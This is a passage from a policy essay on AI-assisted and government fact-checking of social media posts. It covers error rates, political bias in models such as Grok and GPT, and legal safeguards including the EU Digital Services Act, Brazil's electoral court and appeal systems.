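It is reasonable to guess that half of reported posts are true. Wack and Warren studied posts that X users had asked Grok to check. Among the posts on which Grok gave a clear verdict, it rated 51.4 per cent true. This figure depends on Grok's own verdicts, though Perplexity agreed with about four in five of them in a sample.

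Checking only reported posts cuts the number of wrongly flagged authors from 497,500 to 1,000, but it misses the 30,000 false posts that nobody reported. The tool's accuracy may also fall, since people tend to report posts that are hard to judge. At 80 per cent accuracy, 80 per cent of the flagged posts would actually be false.

The last row shows the danger of letting anyone report any post. If a governing party's supporters report 200,000 accurate posts by its critics, the tool wrongly flags another 10,000 posts, all by critics, even if the software is unbiased.

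A real system would do somewhat better than the top two rows show, because it would first discard posts that make no checkable claim, such as holiday pictures. The same arithmetic applies to the remaining posts and to detectors of fakes. The image tool's 99 per cent precision was measured on a collection of suspicious pictures. Its precision would be much lower on ordinary uploads, because almost all of those are genuine.

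### Political bias

Most research on bias in these tools compares left and right. DeVerna and colleagues found in 2025 that the GPT models with search cited mostly reliable sources that leaned left, even after they removed PolitiFact from the count. Renault and colleagues report that Grok and Perplexity rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often than posts from Democratic-leaning accounts.

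Neither finding proves that the models are unfair. Professional fact-checkers and crowds of ordinary raters have also judged Republican-leaning accounts less accurate, and reliable American outlets may lean left on average. But fact-checkers and crowds could share a bias with the models, which learn from what people write. A clearer test would give a model pairs of equally well-supported claims, one from each side, and compare its errors on the two sides.

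In Li and Bakker's study, raters on the left and in the centre preferred the AI notes to human ones by about 10 points, while raters on the right preferred them by only about one. That gap could reflect a slant in the notes or a general distrust of corrections on the right. The AI notes still did at least as well as human ones with every group, which a strongly partisan writer would struggle to achieve.

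He and colleagues limited one chatbot to left-leaning news outlets and another to right-leaning ones, and told each to reflect that outlook. The right-leaning version was slightly less accurate, judging 80 to 86 per cent of true headlines correctly, against 88 to 91 per cent for the left-leaning version. Most participants noticed the slant, but their trust in the headlines usually changed by a similar amount whichever version they used.

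People accepted corrections from the other side, which is reassuring about polarisation. It is less reassuring about official tools, because whoever chooses a chatbot's sources can slant its answers while keeping most of its power to persuade. A chatbot that quotes only ministries may also look less slanted than one that quotes only Fox News.

### True claims that run ahead of official confirmation

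The most important bias in a government's tool is one that favours whoever is in office, left or right. Ordinary models already lean somewhat in that direction. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models conflicting information, attributing each version to a different type of source. Overall, the models favoured information from governments most, followed by newspapers, with individuals and social media users last. That ranking is a sensible default, except in disputes about the government itself.

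A reference set of official sources turns that preference into a rule. The claims it gets wrong are then true ones that officials have not yet confirmed. A leak reveals what an institution chose not to publish. An early warning comes before the authorities have confirmed the danger, as Li Wenliang's did in Wuhan. A corruption report accuses people whose own office would have to confirm it, as with the Malaysian land official. Most people who make such claims are whistleblowers, doctors, local reporters and opposition politicians.

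Such claims can fail the check in two ways. The first is that the official record does not mention the matter. *LLMpedia* (2026) warns that an AI judge without a specific instruction confuses "the evidence does not mention this" with "the evidence refutes this", and so wrongly marks more claims as refuted. As a simple remedy, *LLMpedia* added a third verdict, "insufficient", and a rule that the judge may answer "refuted" only if the evidence contains a statement that contradicts the claim.

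That rule does not help with the second way, in which an official denies the claim. A ministry's statement that the water is safe is the sort of contradiction the rule requires. A tool that follows the rule would answer "insufficient" while the ministry kept quiet and "refuted" once it issued a denial.

Better models reduce ordinary mistakes but not those that come from relying on official denials. Suppose a tool checks a million true posts, including 1,000 leaks and warnings that officials have not yet confirmed, and marks 900 of those 1,000 false because a ministry has denied them. If it also misjudges 1 per cent of the other posts, it makes about 10,900 errors, 8 per cent of them on leaks and warnings. If a new model cuts the ordinary error rate to one in 10,000, the tool makes about 1,000 errors, 90 per cent of them on leaks and warnings. Its developer could truthfully report 99.9 per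 cent accuracy on true posts, even though the tool would still be wrong about nine in ten leaks and warnings.

AI models may already be capable of flagging that a denial from the accused party proves little, which would be a real improvement. But the ministry decides whether its tool may give such answers, and no model can cite a laboratory report that the ministry has left out of the tool's sources.

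A stronger reply from defenders of official sources is that most unconfirmed claims are false. For every doctor with a real warning, there may be dozens of people with an invented one, so a tool that marked all such warnings false would usually be right. That is a good reason to label unconfirmed claims "unconfirmed" and ask for evidence, but not to label them "false", because the few true ones are often those the public most needs to hear early.

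The standard tests will not reveal the problem because they mostly use claims that fact-checkers have settled or major news agencies have reported, which leaves out leaks and warnings that are still in dispute. Retesting the tool later on old cases will not reveal it either. Once the ministry has confirmed the outbreak and added the announcement to the reference set, the tool will give the right answer.

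## Safeguards for official AI labelling

Protection has to come from rules about who decides, what the author is told and how mistakes are corrected, because better software will not stop a ministry from denying a true report. Most of the proposed rules already exist somewhere, often in a weaker form than their supporters want.

### Keeping governments out of their own cases

One rule would bar an authority from issuing verdicts on claims about its own government. A ministry could still publish its records and deny an allegation in its own name, but neither its staff nor its software could mark the allegation "false". Under this rule, India's Fact Check Unit could not have called a newspaper's report on automated takedowns misleading, and Singapore's Minister for Home Affairs could not have ordered a correction to claims about hangings in the state's prisons.

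In 2024 the Bombay High Court provided a partial safeguard by refusing to give official verdicts legal force. Sweden instead limits the subject matter. Its Psychological Defence Agency, which opened in 2022, works on foreign influence campaigns and does not cover domestic debate.

It is hard to say which claims are "about the government". A rumour about a vaccine also concerns the ministry that bought it. A forged circular cancelling an exam concerns the government too, and exposing such forgeries is the Indian unit's most useful work. An exception could let an office state whether it issued a document, but an office embarrassed by a genuine leaked memo could then call it a forgery. The rule also leaves ministers free to judge claims about the opposition, so it would have to cover parties and candidates as well.

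### Separating the checker from the punisher

Under this rule, the body that publishes verdicts could not investigate authors, license platforms or send files to prosecutors, and no court could accept its verdicts as proof. Malaysia's Commission breaks every part of the rule except perhaps the one about courts. The rule would also let people ask an official chatbot about a minister without their question being passed to an investigator.

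Separating the office that checks content from those with the power to punish does not stop them from sharing information privately. Britain's monitoring unit had no power to punish anyone, but it privately sent platforms links to posts it wanted them to review. The checker must therefore be free to publish its findings but barred from referring posts in private. A sensible exception would let it report fraud to the police, provided it published the number of reports.

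### An independent decision-maker

A 2018 French law lets candidates, parties, prosecutors and others ask a judge to stop the artificial or automated mass spread of false claims online in the three months before a national election. The judge has 48 hours to rule. The Constitutional Council narrowed the law to claims that are manifestly false and manifestly likely to distort the vote.

In the first case, in 2019, two politicians asked a Paris court to have Twitter remove a post in which the interior minister, Christophe Castaner, described protesters' entry into a hospital as an attack. The judge refused, finding that the post exaggerated a real event and that nobody had spread it by artificial means. Although the politicians lost, they could take a minister's post to a judge, whereas in Singapore only another minister could have ordered a correction. The strict conditions also mean that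 the French law does little against an ordinary viral lie.

Judges help only if they are independent. In Russia, a court sentenced Ilya Yashin after treating the defence ministry's account as the truth.

### Brazil's electoral court

Brazil gives its judges much wider powers. The Superior Electoral Court organises elections and decides disputes about them. Three of its seven members also sit on the Supreme Court.

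On 20 October 2022, ten days before the presidential run-off between Jair Bolsonaro and Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court adopted a resolution against false claims about the electoral process. Platforms had two hours to obey a removal order, or one hour around election day, and faced fines of at least 100,000 reais for each hour of delay. Once the full court had ruled on a piece of content, the court's president could extend the ruling to identical content without a new case. The court could also suspend accounts that repeatedly spread such claims, and block a platform that kept disobeying.

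New rules in 2024 banned deepfakes in campaigns and required labels on other AI-made campaign material. The rules also created a public collection of the court's removal decisions. Lower electoral judges must follow the full court's rulings on identical content, including rulings that allow the content to stay up.

India's matching rule also applies one order to many copies, but it can start from a police officer's secret notice. A Brazilian order starts from a written ruling that the parties can appeal, so mistakes are easier to trace. But the person who posts a copy was not a party to the original case, and may have posted it to rebut it.

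The 2024 São Paulo mayoral election is the best argument for the court's speed. Just before the first round, the candidate Pablo Marçal posted a forged medical report suggesting that a rival, Guilherme Boulos, had used cocaine. Within about a day, electoral judges ordered the posts removed. A correction after the vote would have come too late to help Boulos.

The complaints against the court are serious. In October 2022 it postponed a documentary about the 2018 stabbing of Bolsonaro until after the run-off, restricting the film before the public could see it. The prosecutor-general challenged the 2022 resolution, partly because it let the court act without waiting for prosecutors, but the Supreme Court upheld the resolution.

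Alexandre de Moraes, then president of the electoral court, was also leading Supreme Court inquiries into false news. In August 2024 the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* published messages in which his Supreme Court aides informally asked the electoral court's disinformation unit for reports on Bolsonaro supporters. Moraes replied that the requests were official and properly documented. Even if they were, he was directing an inquiry while leading the court whose staff supplied material for it. Putting judges in charge instead of ministers therefore does not by itself keep the job of checking claims separate from the power to punish people for them.

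It is unclear whether the court used its powers more sparingly in the October 2026 general election. Figures on how often the full court reversed a single judge, how long that took and how the orders were divided between the political camps would be more useful than the number of removals, which would not settle the question alone.

### Notice and reasons

The European Union's Digital Services Act has applied to platforms of all sizes since February 2024. It requires a platform that removes, demotes or restricts a post to tell the user which law or platform rule it applied, what facts it relied on, whether it used software and how to appeal. When a state authority orders a removal, the order must explain why the content is illegal, and the platform must tell the user about the order.

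The Haryana case behind the Indian High Court's October 2026 ruling on notice shows how notice can reveal that an official lacked the authority to order a takedown. Bar and Bench's *Social media users must be given copy of takedown order* describes how a district police superintendent had Facebook block the page of Haryana 24 News Network. The police said that a director of the company, accused of extortion, was using the page to intimidate the victim. If so, they may have had good grounds to act. But the company went to court, and the judge found that only a higher-ranking officer could issue such an order. The court set the order aside and held that users must receive a copy whenever the police send one to a platform.

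In early December the IT ministry advised platforms to share takedown notices with affected users. According to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026), the advice does not cover blocking orders under section 69A. So the orders that officials justify by national security, which are the hardest to check, stay secret.

The European rule also has a gap. If a platform removes a post under its own rules after an official informally reports it, the platform must say whether a report prompted the decision, but it has to name the person or body that made the report only when strictly necessary. If platforms always had to name a public body that reported a post, British users would have known whether the monitoring unit was involved.

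### Appeals and outside dispute bodies

European users can appeal to the platform and then to a certified outside body. The outside body must normally decide within 90 days, and the platform pays whether it wins or loses. There were eleven such bodies by September 2026, according to Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*.

The table combines figures from the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which adds up the largest platforms' official reports, and *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) by Appeals Centre Europe, an outside body in Dublin.

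| Who decided | Period | Decisions | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms, on users' complaints | From the Act's start to February 2026 | 165 million | 30% |
| Largest platforms, on users' complaints | July to December 2025 | 45.3 million | 39.1% |
| All outside bodies | July to December 2025 | 7,770 | 85.5% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, where it saw the content | October 2025 to September 2026 | Not stated | 74% |

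These reversal rates cover only decisions that people complained about, so they don't mean that platforms get a third of all decisions wrong. Many of the complaints have nothing to do with speech. The online shop SHEIN reversed 93.5 per cent of the decisions its users challenged, while YouTube reversed 9.6 per cent. The 39.1 per cent figure excludes Google Search, which reported 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes.

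The 85.5 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because outside bodies often rule for the user when a platform fails to send them the disputed content. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), for the year to March 2026, lists 7,378 such default rulings among about 10,300 decisions. Users won 88 per cent of all decisions, but 59 per cent of those in which the Centre saw the content.

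Defaults are common because platforms often do not cooperate. In the year to September, Google supplied two of the more than 850 items the Centre requested. Platforms must engage in good faith, but the rulings do not bind them. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* on cases at User Rights, a Berlin dispute body where Eder and Russo work. The final outcome matched User Rights' view in almost 90 per cent of TikTok cases and about 13 per cent of Meta cases.

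An appeal also has to be easy to find. *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that commitments the Commission made binding on 30 November require Meta to simplify reporting and appeals within four months, and to put its reporting tool within two clicks instead of 11 to 20. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, objects that this does not solve the problem of unjustified account suspensions.

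Appeals Centre Europe judges whether a platform applied its own rules correctly and does not take disputes about illegal content, so it cannot help someone whose post was removed because a ministry declared it unlawful. It is better suited to the British kind of case, in which an official suggests a removal and the platform cites its own policy, because a reviewer can reject the platform's reason without knowing who suggested the removal.

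### Appeals that suspend the order

Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to decide a case, long enough for an election or protest to end. A stronger rule would suspend an order as soon as the author appeals. In Singapore, orders stay in force during an appeal, and the Singapore Democratic Party waited almost 22 months for a final ruling while its correction notices still applied.

German administrative law already provides that an objection to an official order normally suspends it, unless a statute provides otherwise or the authority demands immediate enforcement and explains why in writing. The citizen can then ask a court to restore the suspension. This protection is weaker against an office that considers every post urgent, because it can demand immediate enforcement each time.

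Dishonest authors could also exploit the rule by posting a forgery the night before a vote and appealing at once. A compromise would restore the post during the appeal with a notice that an authority disputes it, and give a judge 48 hours, as in France, to decide whether it must come down.

Platforms also need some protection against pointless appeals, but that protection can discourage honest ones. Maynard counts 1.65 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded" complaints in the second half of 2025, almost all of them by YouTube. An official system should limit how many appeals one person can file without barring them from appealing.

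### Trusted flaggers

Under the Digital Services Act, a national regulator can name an organisation with proven expertise as a trusted flagger. Platforms must handle its notices of illegal content first, but they still decide what action to take. The organisation must publish a report on its work every year, and the regulator can withdraw the status if too many of its notices are poor.

Britain's monitoring unit had a similar title without these conditions, and it mainly reported posts that broke platforms' own rules. The European rules would have given its reports of lawful posts no priority.

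The Act requires trusted flaggers to be independent of platforms but not of governments, and police units can qualify. National law also partly determines what content is illegal, so a trusted flagger in a country with a broad fake-news law could report criticism as illegal. In October 2024 Germany's regulator announced the country's first trusted flagger and said that "hate and fake news" could now be removed quickly. After protests it added the word "illegal" to its statement. The law had not changed, but the original wording would have misled anyone who relied on it.

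### Labels in place of removal

A label keeps the evidence public, so readers can see when an authority is wrong. If Meta had labelled the reel of the woman clinging to a pole in Delhi instead of restricting it, people could still have watched the police trying to detain her.

In the most common labelling model, private platforms put warning screens on posts or show them to fewer people. Since March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe has also accepted disputes about these measures. These appeals matter because a label can have much of the effect of a takedown if the platform also hides the post from most users.

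One of the Centre's cases shows how to judge AI-made content without ruling on whether the news is true. A TikTok video showed a newsreader talking about Russian missile strikes on Ukraine, with an artificial voice and matching lip movements. The Centre found that the video broke TikTok's policy on AI-generated content because it used a trusted news source to mislead people. The finding did not depend on whether the missiles had been fired. By mid-April TikTok had not acted on the decision.

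Labels fail when the author must publish them under threat of prison, as in Singapore, or when readers take "made with AI" to mean "untrue". A ministry can easily fix the first problem by putting the notice beside the post under its own name.

### A public log of verdicts and corrections

A useful log would record each claim, the verdict, the evidence, the responsible office, any request to a platform and any later correction. Critics could then count how often an authority had called true reports false. Turkey's published dataset pairs claims with verdicts, but readers also need to know which verdicts turned out to be wrong. If Turkey had recorded that official letters later confirmed a journalist's report of prison unrest, judges in later cases would have had a reason to doubt official denials.

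The European Union publishes platforms' reasons for their decisions in a database that anyone can search. Platforms must also file standardised reports, first due in February 2026, showing how many removal orders they receive from authorities each month, by country, as Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* explains.

The European database records platforms' decisions but not whether they were right, and it is so large that few people can use it without special software. A log of official verdicts would be much smaller, but it would still need to leave out names and links in some cases, because a permanent record of a false accusation harms the person accused.

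### Published reference sets and outside audits

If an authority publishes the sources its AI verification tool uses, outsiders can check whether the tool relies only on press releases. An error audit goes further by testing the tool's answers.

The Digital Services Act is a partial model, since it requires the largest platforms to pay independent auditors to examine them every year. Scott and Jahangir (2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*) found the resulting documents long, legalistic and hard to understand, and built a search tool to help people read them. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the services under this regime (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so the audits now cover a chatbot that people use to check facts. But the audits examine how a company manages broad risks, and do not require it to publish how often its verdicts are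 wrong.

If the authority saved a dated copy of its reference sources every day, auditors could catch the errors on leaks and warnings that ordinary tests miss. When a denied report later proved true, they could retest the claim with the sources from the day of the denial. They should report the result separately, because the overall accuracy figure would hide it.

An authority can defeat an audit by choosing a friendly auditor or by limiting the test to forged circulars. A published list of sources also helps propagandists learn where to plant a story.

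### A "disputed" verdict and Asmolov's proposal

The imagined Malaysian chatbot could answer "disputed" when a newspaper report conflicted with a denial. Asmolov would go much further, with a tool that sorts its answer into verifiable claims, contested interpretations and the assumptions behind them, and that could present a debate between recognisable viewpoints. In a dispute over a protest, it might confirm that police detained thousands of people, then present the arguments over whether the detentions were justified.

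The proposal draws on existing projects, including Polis, software that maps where groups of people agree and disagree. Asmolov expects such a tool to be harder for an authoritarian government to exploit, because it issues no final verdict for the government to control.

One objection to presenting both sides is that it can make a falsehood seem credible. A 2004 study by Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found that about half of a sample of American newspaper stories on global warming gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes, although scientists overwhelmingly agreed that humans were contributing. Companies and governments can exploit this habit by producing a competing account, however weak.

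Asmolov answers that accepting several interpretations does not make all claims equal, and says that telling real disagreement from bad faith is a key difficulty. Separating facts from interpretations helps with disputes over motives, such as whether Singapore's government meant to raise land prices. Disputes over facts, such as the one over Bucha, still need a standard of evidence, and whoever sets it has much of the power that the proposal was meant to remove. Nobody has yet shown that users of such a tool judge claims better.

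### Human review

Officials often promise that a person will check what the software does. For appeals, this would take a modest number of staff. Meta restricted 5.44 million items in India in the first half of 2026. If users appealed against 1 per cent of those restrictions, there would be 54,400 appeals. A reviewer who spent a little under ten minutes on each could handle 50 a day. The work would take 1,088 reviewer-days, so nine people could finish it in six months.

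Ten minutes is enough to review a birthday greeting, but an allegation of bribery takes longer. If each reviewer handled only five appeals a day, the same number of appeals would take 10,880 reviewer-days, or about 87 people working for six months, which a company of Meta's size could still afford.

Checking orders before the software starts copying them would take less work than checking afterwards. Twenty-four reviewers on duty, each handling 50 orders a day, could read all of the roughly 1,200 that Meta received daily, and catching a mistake would prevent around thirty wrongful restrictions on average.

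Human review fails when the reviewer has no real choice. A reviewer who has three hours to decide, and whose employer could lose its legal protection by refusing, will approve almost everything. The Digital Services Act forbids platforms to decide complaints by software alone, but it cannot guarantee that the human reviewer considers each case. Authorities should therefore publish how often reviewers overrule the software. If they almost never do, and outside audits still find errors, the review is a formality.

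### Several verifiers and crowd-written notes

Competition between verifiers lets people seek another decision after a wrong verdict. In Hungary, users can take a dispute to a body whose fees the national regulator sets, or to two others that accept cases in Hungarian.

Competition for users can also damage quality. Sullivan and colleagues, who coordinate a working group of platforms, describe a laboratory experiment that influenced the Digital Services Act. Platforms in the experiment made more accurate decisions when users could appeal to an outside body. But that body's rulings were binding, and users paid a fee, refunded only if they won. In the real system, rulings are not binding because lawmakers feared privatising justice, and the bodies dropped their fees to attract users. Although the platforms have an interest in fewer complaints, the experiment does not show that a free, non-binding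 system works equally well.

Crowd-written notes spread labelling decisions among many volunteers. In a 2021 experiment by Jennifer Allen and colleagues, small, politically balanced groups of ordinary Americans rated news stories, and their ratings matched those of professional fact-checkers about as closely as the fact-checkers' ratings matched each other. Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs found in 2024 that readers put more trust in notes that explained the context than in plain warnings.

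The main weakness of community notes is that they appear too slowly. A 2025 study of X by Isaac Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by nearly half once a note appeared, but by only about 12 per cent over a post's lifetime, because much of the sharing had already happened. Most proposed notes never appear, because a note needs support from raters who usually disagree with each other. That rule makes it hard for one party to control the notes, but it may also block an accurate note about a scandal that divides the parties.

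Competing verifiers protect people only if they are free to reach different conclusions. Governments can also organise crowds. Asmolov reports that during the pandemic, a Russian state-sponsored project called Coronafake had users collect news reports that contradicted official figures, including the number of deaths.

### Emergencies, foreign campaigns and private platforms

Nearly every safeguard takes time, which a disaster may not allow. An emergency exception should therefore let an authority act before completing them, but its orders should expire after 48 hours unless a judge renews them. The authority should publish each order once the danger has passed. The exception should cover immediate physical danger but not damage to confidence in the government, which is one of the grounds for issuing orders under Singapore's law.

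Foreign campaigns raise a different problem, because a court order has little effect on a military intelligence unit abroad. France's Viginum, founded in 2021, looks for foreign involvement and coordinated or automated posting, as well as misleading content. It publishes technical reports but cannot order removals. Evidence that one operator controls 500 accounts is easier to check than a verdict on what those accounts post. Officials may treat a citizen who shares the same opinion as part of the campaign, so any restriction should apply to the fake accounts and not to the opinion.

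Private platforms already have much of the control that defenders of official checking warn they would gain if it were weakened. According to the European Commission, 99 per cent of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced their own terms rather than responding to reports of illegal content. Platform owners can change those terms at will, and in January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop using professional fact-checkers in the United States. Requiring platforms to give reasons for their decisions and hear appeals limits their power without letting ministers decide what is true.

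Governments can also strengthen official checking of their own statements, where it is weakest. The UK Statistics Authority reports to Parliament and publicly corrects politicians who misuse official figures. In 2017 its chair, David Norgrove, rebuked Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, for repeating the claim that leaving the European Union would give Britain control of £350 million a week. The authority cannot order anyone to withdraw a statement, and Johnson wrote back rejecting the criticism, but voters could read both letters.
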